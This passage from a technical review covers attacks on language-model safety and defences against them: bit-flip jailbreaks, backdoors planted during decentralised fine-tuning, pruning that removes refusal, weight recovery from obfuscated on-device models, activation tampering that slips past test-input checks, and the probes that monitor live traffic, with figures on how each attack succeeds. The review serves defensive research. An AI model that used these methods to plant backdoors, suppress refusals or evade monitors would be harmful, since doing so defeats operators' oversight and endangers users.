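That test, however, was a simulation in which any bit could be flipped. On the real card, the two useful faults both changed the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1, which always produces a weight with a magnitude of at least 2. Such a weight may fall outside the normal range of many layers, so clipping could work better on this kind of hardware than the simulation suggests.

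Defences designed for prompt attacks had the same weakness. Asking the model to consider the user's intention before answering lowered the attack's success rate from 89% to 8%, but the rate returned to 89% when the attacker chose the flips with that defence in place. The attacker in these tests knows which defence the operator uses, which is a demanding but reasonable standard for a security measure.

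A defender could use fewer resources by sending the model regular test requests, like those for checking a steering vector. Even at PrisonBreak's lowest success rate on the real GPU, 69%, an altered model would refuse five plain harmful requests in a row only about 0.3% of the time. This check would fail against an attacker who makes the model misbehave only when a prompt contains a secret word.

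### Holding one slice of a model in training

*Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, April 2026) describes an attack that aims to plant a backdoor triggered by secret words. The attacker is the participant described earlier, who holds one middle stage of the model while a group fine-tunes it, and who never sees any text.

The attacker needs to know the base model and exactly which layers their stage contains. Before the shared training begins, they can train a copy of the model to give harmful answers when a trigger word appears, changing only the layers they will later control. During the shared training, they gradually add the resulting weight changes to their stage, while the other participants train theirs honestly.

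Ersoy and colleagues tested this on a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion weights, which they split into four stages of four layers each. The participants trained the model together on conversations about finance. After training, a safety classifier judged about 80% of the model's replies to harmful prompts safe, but only 6% when the prompt contained the trigger word. The attack hardly changed how well the model learned the finance data, so participants watching its progress would have had little reason to suspect it.

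The trigger still worked on more than 60% of harmful prompts after the finished model went through another round of safety training. When the attacker added the whole change at the start of the shared training instead of gradually, the later safety training removed it. How long such a backdoor lasts therefore depends on how the attacker introduces it, and a developer cannot assume that a final round of safety training will remove it.

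This is good evidence that someone can plant a backdoor without seeing any text, but it comes from one small model, one dataset and one choice of stage. The attacker also controlled a quarter of the layers. In a network with more participants, each would hold a smaller share, and the experiment does not show whether the attack would still work.

### Checking what passes between the stages

The participants could check one another's messages. Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, place trusted computers called verifiers between the stages. Several workers hold copies of each stage and process different batches of text, and the verifier keeps a running average m of the activations they send:

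m_t = βm_{t−1} + (1 − β)h̄_t

Here h̄_t is the workers' average at step t, and β controls how slowly the running average changes. With β = 0.9, an old value of 10 and a new average of 20 give 11. The verifier measures how far each worker's message lies from the running average and flags distances that are unusual compared with recent ones. It does the same for gradients. A worker that sends one extremely abnormal message, or several less abnormal ones, is removed from the network.

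In the main experiments, 128 workers, a quarter of them malicious, trained a model with 0.6 billion weights. SENTINEL caught nearly all the workers who tampered with activations. It missed all those who reversed the sign of all or part of their gradients, though these attacks did fairly little harm to training. On a model with 4 billion weights, it caught 69% of the workers who tampered with activations.

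Dolatabadi and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that tampering too small to detect can shift the result of training by only a limited amount. This is reassuring about sabotage but offers little reassurance about backdoors. Ersoy's attack barely affected the training loss, and activations on text without the trigger may look almost normal. *SENTINEL* focuses on attempts to disrupt training, and Dolatabadi and colleagues list backdoors among the remaining threats.

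The method also depends on trusted verifiers, an initial period with only honest workers, and an honest majority at every stage. If the network assigns workers at random, the paper guarantees such majorities with probability at least 1 − ε when the number of malicious workers is no more than

dp/2 − p√((d/2) ln(p/ε))

where p is the number of stages and d the number of workers at each. For 16 stages with 100 workers each and ε = 0.05, the limit is about 528 of the 1,600 workers. But with eight workers per stage, as in the main experiments, the formula gives a negative number and so guarantees nothing. Ersoy's experiment had only one participant per stage, which leaves no majority to compare with.

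A network could instead have a second worker repeat every calculation. Dolatabadi and colleagues say this older method detects every attack they studied, but it halves training speed, from 12,966 tokens per second to 6,483 in their comparison. It should also expose a backdoor if the second worker independently calculates how the weights should change, but not if it reuses the first worker's altered weights, because the two results will then agree.

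### How few neurons refusal depends on

Making one weight thousands of times larger can interfere with behaviour that normally depends on many others, so PrisonBreak doesn't show that a model's safety depends on only about 20 weights. Pruning gives better evidence of what safety depends on, because it only removes parts of the model. Researchers set the weights of chosen neurons, the small computing units inside each block, to zero and see what the model can no longer do.

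*Addition by Subtraction*, by Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (November 2026), reviews several such studies, including one from 2024 by Wei and colleagues. Pruning 1% to 5% of neurons greatly weakened refusal and did little harm to general ability. This can be only a few thousand neurons, but each has thousands of weights, so pruning them changes millions of weights. Refusal is concentrated in a small part of the model, though a larger part than the bit-flip results might suggest. Some of these neurons also have other functions, so they are not a self-contained safety module.

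Dashtbani and Dmitrienko tried to spread refusal across more neurons. They identified the neurons it depended on most and switched them off a few at a time while training the model to prefer safe answers, so the remaining neurons had to take over. They then switched the original neurons back on, which left the model with both the old refusal mechanism and the new one.

They then attacked the repaired models with two pruning methods, TwinBreak and NeuroStrike, and by removing the refusal direction. The scores below run from 0, for no useful harmful content, to 1. Each arrow shows the change from the original model to the repaired one:

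| Model | TwinBreak | NeuroStrike | Refusal direction removed | Repaired model, TwinBreak with three times the pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.50 → 0.05 | 0.80 → 0.08 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.84 → 0.03 | 0.75 → 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.79 → 0.37 | 0.57 → 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.89 → 0.44 | 0.70 → 0.09 | 0.29 |

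The repair used TwinBreak to find the neurons, so its success against the other two attacks is more impressive. On Gemma, the same training without pruning lowered the TwinBreak score only to 0.52, and switching off random neurons lowered it to 0.50. Most of the improvement therefore came from switching off the right neurons. General test scores changed little, and the models refused few additional harmless requests, although the training had included other prompts from the same over-refusal test.

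Tripling the pruning is a fairly weak test of an attacker who knows about the repair and could look for the new neurons differently. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko also exclude attackers who fine-tune the model, and they did not test bit flips. Spreading refusal across more neurons may help less against bit flips, because PrisonBreak seems to leave the refusal signal in place and make the model answer despite it.

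## Keeping part of the model out of reach

Attackers can interfere only with the parts of a model they can reach. A company might therefore put part of a phone's model in protected hardware, keep some layers on its own server, or let researchers work on a model only through a controlled interface.

Restricting access to part of a model can protect its secrecy, so that outsiders cannot learn the weights, or its integrity, so that it computes what its developer intended even if an outsider tries to interfere. Most schemes for partly protected models aim at secrecy, because developers fear that someone will copy an expensive product. But a jailbreak changes what the model does, and an attacker may not need to know the weights to do that.

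### How protected hardware uses an open processor

The trusted execution environment on a consumer device is usually too small and slow to run a language model. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives the memory of ARM TrustZone, a common type on phones, as 16 to 64 megabytes. A single weight matrix in Llama-3 8B takes 224 megabytes in the number format these schemes use. Designers therefore keep the secrets and the lighter operations in the protected area and send the large matrix multiplications to the device's graphics processor, which the owner controls.

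Suppose that a layer has to multiply an activation x by a weight matrix W. A typical scheme works like this:

1. The developer disguises W in advance, for example by rescaling its columns and shuffling their order. This gives W̃ = WDΠ, where D contains the scales and Π the shuffle. The disguised matrix goes into ordinary memory, while D and Π stay in the protected area.
2. The protected area sends out the activation. Some schemes first add random noise m to hide it.
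3. The open processor multiplies x + m by W̃ and returns the result.
4. The protected area reverses the shuffle and the scaling, then subtracts the effect of the noise.

The last step recovers the correct answer because

(x + m)W̃Π⁻¹D⁻¹ − mW = (x + m)W − mW = xW

For example, let x = (2, 3) and let W have rows (1, 4) and (2, 1), so the correct product xW is (8, 11). The developer multiplies the columns of W by 2 and 5 and swaps them, which gives rows (20, 2) and (5, 4). The protected area adds the noise (10, 20) to x and sends (12, 23) to the processor, which returns (355, 116). Swapping these back and dividing by 2 and 5 gives (58, 71). Subtracting the noise's effect, (50, 60), leaves (8, 11).

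Reversing the shuffle and scaling takes little work, but calculating mW takes as much work as the multiplication the scheme was meant to avoid. Saini and colleagues found that this calculation takes more than 70 milliseconds per layer for Llama-3 8B, or over two seconds per token.

### Noise prepared in advance

A designer can save this time by preparing a few noise vectors n₁ to n_K when the system starts, together with their effects n₁W to n_KW. For each request, the protected area combines them with fresh random coefficients:

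m = α₁n₁ + … + α_K n_K

The effect of m is the same combination of the stored effects. With ten stored vectors, the calculation takes 0.23 milliseconds per layer instead of 70.

Saini and colleagues showed in February 2026 that this shortcut can reveal the whole model. The noise has random coefficients but always stays within the same ten dimensions, out of 14,336 at the relevant point in Llama-3 8B. An attacker who observes enough masked values can identify those dimensions and ignore them. If all the noise were a multiple of (3, 4), for instance, it would change an activation (a, b) but not the quantity 4a − 3b. After excluding the noisy dimensions, the attacker can discover the secret shuffle and use it to unlock the weights.

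Recovering one layer's shuffle took about 6 minutes for Llama-3 8B and 101 minutes for a model with 405 billion weights. The reconstructed 8B model scored the same as the original on a test of arithmetic word problems. It ran at 240 tokens per second instead of 18 because it no longer needed the protected area.

Storing more noise vectors, or using a random selection of them each time, only delayed the attack. Generating fresh noise for every request avoids the flaw but makes the system 37 to 55 times slower. With a 128-token prompt, the user would wait 187 seconds for the first token, compared with 3.6 seconds with stored noise.

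The attack targeted a simulated version of TransLinkGuard, a published scheme, using precomputed noise. Saini and colleagues argue that such a scheme would need precomputation to run at a usable speed. Their result is strong evidence against reusing noise in this way, but it doesn't show that every method of disguising a model fails.

### Disguised weights that keep a pattern

The disguised weights are also vulnerable, because the device's owner can copy them and study them indefinitely. Companies often make a private model by fine-tuning a public one, which tends to change the direction of each column of weights only slightly. Rescaling a column doesn't change its direction, and shuffling only changes its position, so an attacker can compare the two models and match each disguised column to the public column that points in nearly the same direction.

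*Game of Arrows* (2025) used this method to break five schemes and proposed a replacement, ArrowCloak. ArrowCloak changes the direction of each column w_i by adding some multiple of a secret vector v:

w̄_i = p_i w_i + q_i v

Each column has its own scale p_i and multiple q_i, but all the columns in a matrix share the same v. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, August 2026) used this shared v to break the scheme. Since v is mixed into every column in different amounts, it shows up as the main direction in which the columns vary. The attacker can estimate v, remove it and match the columns as before.

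The attack recovered at least 99.9% of the hidden column order in each of six tests on language and image models. Three rebuilt classifiers agreed with the originals on 94% to 99.5% of inputs. For BERT, a small language model, the attack took under 12 seconds and never queried the protected model.

ArrowCloak's designers argued that recovering the weights was as hard as Learning with Errors, a problem that many encryption schemes rely on. To prove this, they would have had to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve Learning with Errors. Liu and colleagues point out that the designers had only rewritten ArrowCloak to look like an instance of the problem. *MOSAIC*, a preprint from July 2026, also found a flaw in the argument but did not attack the scheme itself.

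The attack needs the public model that the private one came from. With an unrelated version of GPT-2, it recovered only 0.09% of the column order, and the rebuilt classifier was right 52% of the time on a binary task. A model whose starting weights were never public should therefore resist this attack. Keeping the name of the public model secret helps less, because an attacker who tries the right model will see the columns match far more clearly.

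Adding more secret vectors makes the weights harder to rebuild, but the protected area then has more work to do. Liu and colleagues measured this trade-off on BERT:

| Secret vectors per matrix | Rebuilt model agrees with original | Correction work, compared with doing every multiplication in the protected area |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 95.5% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 90.0% | 25% |
| 256 | 74.4% | 50% |
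| 512 | 48.1% | 100% |

The task again has two possible answers, so 48% agreement is about what chance would produce. By that point, the protected area does as much arithmetic as it would if it performed all the multiplications itself. The last column counts operations, so actual running times could differ.

The weakness extends beyond ArrowCloak. In September, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, showed that the disguises in seven published schemes are all special cases of one formula:

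W̃ = (W + S + L)DΠ

S alters a small number of entries, and L adds a mask built from a few shared directions, as ArrowCloak does. D is again the scaling and Π the shuffle. Even when a scheme uses all four operations, an attacker can still recover enough information about the columns' directions to rebuild a useful model.

Zhou and colleagues tested five of these schemes and the full combination on classification tasks, using models with up to 1.5 billion weights. Their rebuilt models averaged 90% to 91% accuracy, compared with 91% for an attacker who had the real weights and 63% for one who had only the public model and the same small amount of training data. Some schemes change the disguise regularly to stop attackers accumulating observations. This can help the attack, which compares several disguises of the same weights.

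The team also proposed a stronger scheme that blends columns together and rows together. The rebuilt models averaged 62% against it, no better than starting from the public model. A prototype took roughly 0.9 seconds for one block of BERT, about as long as ArrowCloak.

This is encouraging, but Zhou and colleagues did not adapt their attack to the new scheme, and they do not claim that the scheme is secure in general. ArrowCloak also withstood the attack it was designed against, but failed against a later one. In one of the nine tests of the new scheme, the rebuilt model scored 67%, compared with 51% for the public model alone, so the disguised weights may still have leaked useful information.

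### Why secret weights may not protect refusals

If the weights leak, the device's owner has white-box access and can remove the refusal direction permanently. Keeping the weights secret prevents that, but the benefit is smaller when the private model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, because the attacker can already download the public model and remove its refusals. Secrecy then protects only the knowledge and skills that the developer added.

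Even if the weights stay secret, the owner controls the processor that does most of the arithmetic. Adding noise to a value hides it but does not stop anyone from changing it. Suppose the correct result is 8 and the noise adds 50, so the processor should return 58. If the owner makes it return 61, the protected area subtracts 50 and gets 11. The owner has increased the activation by 3 without knowing the original value or the noise.

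Scaling and shuffling make such changes harder to target, because the owner doesn't know which entry they are changing or by how much, but Korznikov and colleagues found that even random changes to activations sometimes stop a model from refusing. Some schemes also reveal more than necessary. Soter, for example, disguises its weights but sends activations to the processor in plain form, so the owner can read them as well as interfere with the results.

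Hiding the weights alone would probably not stop a device's owner from jailbreaking the model through its activations. This is an inference from how the schemes work, since none of the three 2026 analyses tested refusals. Liu's and Zhou's teams both assume that the owner runs the system as intended and only observes it, which excludes tampering.

Saini and colleagues do consider tampering, and mention that an attacker might alter the computation to get past security filters. Soter and another scheme, TSQP, try to detect this by mixing test inputs with the real ones. The protected area already knows the correct answers to the tests, so a wrong answer reveals interference. To save time, it builds each test from a fixed set of stored examples:

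test = α₁m₁ + … + α_K m_K

The operation F is linear, which means that the correct answer is the same combination of the stored answers F(m₁) to F(m_K).

Like precomputed noise, these tests always lie within the same few dimensions (ten in Soter's case), so an attacker can learn to recognise them. The processor can then answer the tests correctly and alter everything else. In simulations, this worked every time once the attacker had collected enough examples. The simulated activations came from a normal distribution, so the result might differ somewhat for a real language model. The simulations show that tampering could escape these checks, but not that it would make a model comply with harmful requests.

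Checks that do not reuse a small stored set would avoid this flaw but take more work. They would also protect only the calculations they cover, so the owner could change any activations that pass from one open layer to the next without returning to the protected area.

Another solution is to include the graphics processor in the protected area, which should protect both secrecy and integrity if the hardware is sound. But Liu and colleagues say mature support is still largely limited to recent Nvidia server hardware, so it suits a company renting machines in a data centre better than one selling phones. It also wouldn't stop jailbreaks that work through the prompt.

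### Splitting a model between customer and provider

A company can also keep some layers on its own server and let the customer run the rest. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) discusses this as a possible step before releasing all the weights. The company could monitor use of the model, improve its safeguards and stop the service if necessary, whereas it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

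The customer may be able to reconstruct the missing layers. They can train a substitute to imitate the complete model, or try to work out the hidden weights from the server's inputs and outputs. According to Casper and colleagues, attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden portions of the small models that researchers have mostly studied. It is less clear how much harder this gets as the model grows or the company hides more of it. Early work on large language models also hasn't measured how the position of the split affects vulnerability, or tested a wide range of attacks.

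These gaps exist partly because researchers have usually split models for other reasons, such as running a large model on a small device or keeping the user's text private. A company therefore has little evidence for deciding whether to withhold four layers or twenty.

Splitting also slows the model down, because the customer's device and the server must communicate for every new token. If a round trip takes 50 milliseconds, a 500-token answer takes an extra 25 seconds. Casper and colleagues consider some overhead unavoidable, though better designs could send less data or fewer messages.

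Integrity is a concern for split models as well as partly protected ones. A customer who runs the early layers can change the activations before sending them to the server, and one who runs the later layers can change them after the server returns them. Arditi and colleagues suppressed refusal in Llama-3 8B by changing activations at a single layer, so a customer might not need access to the server's layers to suppress refusal. Korznikov and colleagues found that steering worked best in early and middle layers, which suggests that giving customers only the last few layers would be safer. Both conclusions are inferences from experiments on complete models.

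Unlike a phone manufacturer, the company can refuse requests, close accounts and examine the activations that arrive, because every request has to pass through its server. But if the customer runs the final layers, the company may not see the finished answer, so it cannot rely on an ordinary output filter.

Some proposals do not need a server to run part of the model. *Taylor Unswift* (2024) suggested releasing the weights converted into the terms of a mathematical series. Users could run the model in this form but could not easily recover the original weights. The conversion also deliberately slowed the model down to discourage large-scale misuse. Like the schemes for phones, it mainly protected ownership.

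Casper and colleagues discuss two further options, hardware locking and homomorphic encryption, but expect both to be useful only in niche cases. Hardware locking ties a model to approved machines, but requires specialised equipment that many developers could not afford. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A developer could release an encrypted model and remain the only one able to encrypt inputs for it. However, current systems can handle only models with tens of millions of weights, hundreds of times fewer than Llama-3 8B has.

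### Controls on research access

Researchers and evaluators often need to inspect a model's internals, so a company cannot hide everything from them. It can instead control who gets access, what they can do and what information they can take away.

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) mainly controls who gets access. NDIF's *The Fabric* says that its free computing resources are for educational and research users with a US affiliation or collaborator. These users must create an account through an identity service, and can then "fully examine and modify every step" of a model's computation. The models include Llama 3.1 405B, according to NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*.

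That is reasonable for open-weight models, which anyone can download. A company offering the same access to a closed model would probably want to limit what users can change.

NDIF's design could make such limits easier to enforce. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues explain that the user's software converts an experiment into a graph, a complete description of its operations and how they connect, before sending it to the server. An operator could therefore offer a read-only mode by rejecting every graph that writes to the model, and could also limit how much data each experiment returns. The design would allow both controls, but NDIF does not say it uses them.

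*Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes a tool that reads activations without editing them and runs inside the software companies use to serve models to customers. The operator lists the layers and tokens to read in a configuration file, and the tool sends copies of those activations to a monitoring program, which can let a request continue, flag it or stop it. The tool's logs record the size and type of the activations but not their contents, and can leave out the user's prompt.

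Khatri built the tool for operators to run their own monitoring programs, not to give outsiders access. A company that used it to run an outsider's program would still need to check the code or isolate it from the rest of the system.

With read-only access, users could not remove a refusal direction through that interface, but they could still find one. They could then use it wherever they had write access to the same model, such as a steering service that accepts uploaded vectors. An operator offering both services would need to assess their risks together. Reading the model's internals could also help an attacker design better prompts.

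The three access tiers that Charnock and colleagues propose for outside evaluators do not reliably indicate how easily someone could obtain harmful answers. The second tier does not let evaluators change activations, but it lets them fine-tune the model, which can also remove refusals. Even the first tier can include a "helpful-only" version that the company never trained to refuse harmful requests, so an evaluator with that version would not need a jailbreak.

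The company therefore has to rely on choosing trustworthy evaluators and controlling what they take away. To make deeper access safe, Charnock and colleagues recommend temporary accounts, records of what each person did, confidentiality agreements and, where necessary, supervised work at the company's offices. Many of these measures are common in other industries, but the paper does not show that AI companies generally use them for this purpose.

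Evaluators often get only black-box access, but a company can still confirm a finding without sharing the underlying data. Charnock and colleagues give the example of OpenAI, which told METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results.

Rate limits are harder to set for evaluators than for ordinary customers. Strict limits would slow an attacker who needs hundreds of attempts to find a harmful vector. But Charnock and colleagues warn that the limits on commercial products can also prevent evaluators from collecting enough answers for statistically reliable results. A company could give approved evaluators a higher limit, but it would then depend more on vetting them and on its records of what they do.

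## Activation probes that guard deployed models

A company that hosts a model can read all of its activations, including those that customers never see. It can therefore train a probe to score conversations for signs of misuse while the model is still writing its answer. Zhao and colleagues' results give some reason to expect this to work, because the harmfulness signal often stayed high even when a jailbreak had stopped the model from refusing.

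Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI (which develops the Beam model) all published probes for live traffic in 2026. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) also lists probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, although that system looks for misbehaviour by the model, not jailbreaks by its users.

### How a linear probe scores each token

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a probe that Anthropic built to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. At every token t, it calculates

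p_t = σ(w · h_t + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here h_t holds the model's activations at that token, w holds one learned weight for each activation, and b is a constant. The sum w · h_t + b is the probe's logit, and σ turns it into a probability that the exchange is harmful. A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5. Like the refusal direction, w is a direction in activation space, but it is learned by training the probe to separate harmful exchanges from harmless ones as well as possible, rather than computed by subtracting one average from another.

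The probe needs little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the number of operations for Gemma 3 27B, counting 46 layers with 4,096 activations each. A probe that reads all of them needs one multiplication and one addition per activation, or about 377,000 operations per token. A separate language model with 4 billion weights would need about 8 billion operations to process the same token, about 20,000 times as many.

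In earlier Anthropic work, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model. Much of the newer probe's improvement comes from how Anthropic trained it.

### Judging an answer before it is finished

To stop a harmful answer partway through, the probe has to produce a score at every token. A single odd token could then block a harmless answer, so Anthropic averages the logits over the last M tokens:

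z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−M+1})/M

Suppose M is 4 and the logits are −3, −3, 5 and −3. The third token alone has a harm probability of 0.99, but the average logit is −1, which gives 0.27. If all four logits are 2, the average gives 0.88, even though no token reaches 5.

Anthropic used a 16-token window and found that much shorter or longer ones worked less well. Averaging also delays the alarm. If the logits jump from −3 to 5 and stay there, a 16-token average takes seven tokens to rise above zero. In live use, the company replaces the window with a running average that gives older tokens steadily less weight, because that requires storing only one number between tokens.

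The training labels cause another difficulty because they apply to whole exchanges. Suppose two conversations open with the same ordinary chemistry question, but only one later turns to something dangerous. Standard training labels the shared opening harmful in one and harmless in the other, which pushes the probe towards a score of 0.5 for a harmless question.

Anthropic's training therefore gives most weight to the tokens that the probe currently scores as most harmful. At Anthropic's setting, a token with an average logit of 2 counts about 55 times as much as one with −2. The innocent opening of a harmful conversation hardly affects training, so the probe can score it as harmless. Training heavily penalises a confident alarm in a harmless conversation, which makes sense in a system where one alarm ends the answer.

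The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier jailbreak attempts, with the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded when the probe read all layers, and more succeeded when it read fewer. The probe also performed worse without either the averaging or the weighting. However, the people who wrote these attacks had no chance to adapt to the probe.

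### Sending doubtful cases to a second model

In Anthropic's full system, a high probe score does not block anything directly. It sends the exchange to a text classifier, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 that reads the answer in the context of the prompt. The system then combines the two logits:

z_final = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier

A probe logit of 2 and a classifier logit of −4 give 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, or a probability of 0.33. The text classifier can therefore correct many of the probe's false alarms, but it never runs on exchanges that the probe scored too low to pass on. The combination caught more attacks than either classifier alone. One likely reason is that the probe's scores on jailbreak attempts agreed less with the text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other, so their mistakes were more independent.

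Anthropic trialled the system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025, alongside its existing safeguards. The probe forwarded about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system marked 0.05% for refusal.

The probe saves compute by passing only 5.5% of exchanges to the text classifier. If running that classifier on one exchange takes 1 unit of compute, Anthropic's previous design averaged 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, because it screened every exchange with a model that used about a third as much compute and passed on roughly 10%. The probe itself uses almost no compute, so the new average is about 0.055 units, or an eighth as much.

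Anthropic also offered outside testers up to $35,000 for a jailbreak that worked on as many as possible of eight weapons-related questions. It counted a jailbreak as a high-risk vulnerability if it answered more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts on the new system and found one. Anthropic had tested three earlier designs in much the same way:

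| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Live queries refused | Cost relative to the oldest design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier reading both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

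The new system clearly uses far less compute, and the probe doesn't seem to have noticeably weakened it. The improvement in security is less certain because so few vulnerabilities were found. If the new system were only as secure as the one with two text classifiers, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 48% of the time. At the oldest design's rate, they would still produce one or none about 12% of the time. These calculations assume that discoveries are independent, and the designs also guarded different Claude models.

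Nobody in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions in half the detail an unguarded model gives. The design with two text classifiers had no comparable failure in its own bounty, but experts working outside the programme later broke it with automated tools and a great deal of effort. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that by October 2026 the company had built an automated system at least as good as its bounty participants at finding jailbreaks of its biological weapons classifiers. A well-equipped attacker could probably find more than the bounty participants did.

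### Long prompts and Google's probes for Gemini

A harmful request can be a tiny part of a very long prompt, such as a few lines in a large codebase. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. Training on long prompts would have cost more than ten times as much, so they looked for probe designs that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

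The probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which are hard to identify because security professionals make very similar requests. They use activations from one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, taken from the prompt and not the answer.

The simplest design averages the probe's logits over all tokens. If 20 harmful tokens score 5 and 80 harmless ones score −1, the average is 0.2. With 9,980 harmless tokens instead of 80, the average falls to −0.99, and the probe misses the request.

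An attention probe uses a weighted average, in which the weights also depend on the activations:

score = Σ_j exp(q · y_j)(v · y_j) / Σ_j exp(q · y_j)

Here y_j is a processed version of the activation at token j, q determines how much that token counts, and v determines how harmful it looks. Tokens with a higher q · y get more weight, but each token's share shrinks as the prompt gets longer. A token with q · y = 5 gets about 60% of the total weight among 100 tokens with q · y = 0, but only 1.5% among 10,000 of them. Kramár and colleagues also found that attention probes raised too many false alarms on long prompts.

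One of their new designs, MultiMax, replaces the average with a maximum:

score = Σ_k max_j (v_k · y_j)

Each v_k scores tokens for a different sign of harm, and only its highest score counts, so harmless text elsewhere in the prompt can't dilute the result. But a longer prompt contains more harmless tokens that might score highly by accident. Another design reduces this risk by averaging scores over windows of ten tokens and taking the highest average, much as Anthropic's smoothing requires several suspicious tokens in a row. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that writes and improves programs automatically, was also used to search for designs, and one of its results outperformed the older probes.

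The best probes classified prompts with about as few errors as Gemini 2.5 Flash or Pro, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google's team also tried a cascade, with a different rule from Anthropic's. Their system uses the probe's classification when the score is very low or very high, and sends the prompt to Gemini otherwise. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave fewer errors than using either classifier alone, though the uncertainty was large.

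Google has since deployed probes informed by this work in public versions of Gemini. But Kramár and colleagues say that the probes needed varied training examples as well as design changes, and that jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations remained difficult. They also acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

The two companies measured different things, although this sounds much less reassuring than Anthropic's results. Anthropic's testers faced a system that also checked the answer and used a text classifier on suspicious exchanges. A jailbreak counted only if it worked on at least six of eight questions, which is harder than getting the single answer that some attackers need.

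### Reflection AI's probe for long agent sessions

An agent may work for hours on legitimate tasks before a user asks it to do something harmful, which it may refuse. A useful monitor has to identify the harmful part of the session, not just flag the session as suspicious. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built Reflection AI's Iris Cyber Probe to do this for Beam, a model with 501 billion weights.

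The probe reads 5,120 activations from one layer, condenses them to 64 numbers and uses these to update a memory of 128 numbers. In the type of memory it uses, known as a minGRU, each number changes according to

m_t = (1 − g_t) m_{t−1} + g_t c_t

The new value c_t and the gate g_t, which lies between 0 and 1, both depend on the current token's activations. If the old value is 4 and c_t is 0, a gate of 0.05 gives 3.8 and a gate of 0.9 gives 0.4. Anthropic's running average always decays at the same rate, but this probe can learn to retain the effect of a suspicious request for a long time and discard the effect of routine text quickly.

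For training, Reflection divided about 52,000 recorded sessions, called traces, into chunks that each contained one request, action or explanation. A language model labelled over a million of these chunks as harmful or harmless by working through a series of questions about the company's policy. The team then compared the probe with several language models that read the text, including Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. They set each monitor's threshold to flag at most about 5% of the benign traces in a validation set, and applied it to new data:

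| Flagged | Iris Cyber Probe | Kimi K3 reading the text |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Benign chunks | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Traces containing harm | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Entirely benign traces | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| Isolated harmful requests | 78.7% | 75.5% |
| Isolated benign requests | 5.7% | 2.9% |

The probe's lead is 20 percentage points on harmful chunks but only 1.5 points on whole traces, so it is much better at locating harm within a session but only slightly better at detecting that a session contains any. On isolated requests, the text monitors did better than the probe at equally low false-alarm rates. At a stricter setting, which aimed to flag 1% of benign traces, the probe caught 65.0% of harmful chunks and Kimi K3 caught 27.7%.

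The comparison also favours the probe in some respects. Reflection trained it on labels from the same process that produced the test labels, whereas Kimi K3 received only written instructions and made one judgement per chunk. The test left out chunks that the labelling process could not settle, which probably removed many of the hardest cases. The labels also contain errors. The team examined chunks labelled benign that the probe had flagged in harmful traces, and many appeared to be harmful.

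An alarm has to come early enough to be useful. In the 2,828 harmful test traces, the first alarm came before the first harmful chunk 10% of the time, during it 56% of the time, and after it 28% of the time, when an agent might already have done some damage. In the remaining 6%, there was no alarm.

Reflection also replayed attacks by Shade, an automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan. Shade had succeeded in 8.27% of its attempts against Beam. The probe would have left 0.56% unflagged by the end of the successful reply, and it raised most of its alarms before the reply began. At least one attack had succeeded for 77 of the 88 harmful behaviours tested, and for 16 of them the probe missed at least one successful attack. Shade had never faced the probe, so it could not adjust its attacks to evade it.

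Running the probe live on a separate fifth GPU reduced the total output of a four-GPU system serving 64 users by 0.6%. Counting the fifth GPU, output per GPU fell by about 20%. When the probe instead shared one of the original four GPUs, total output fell by 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

### Why the false-alarm rates are not comparable

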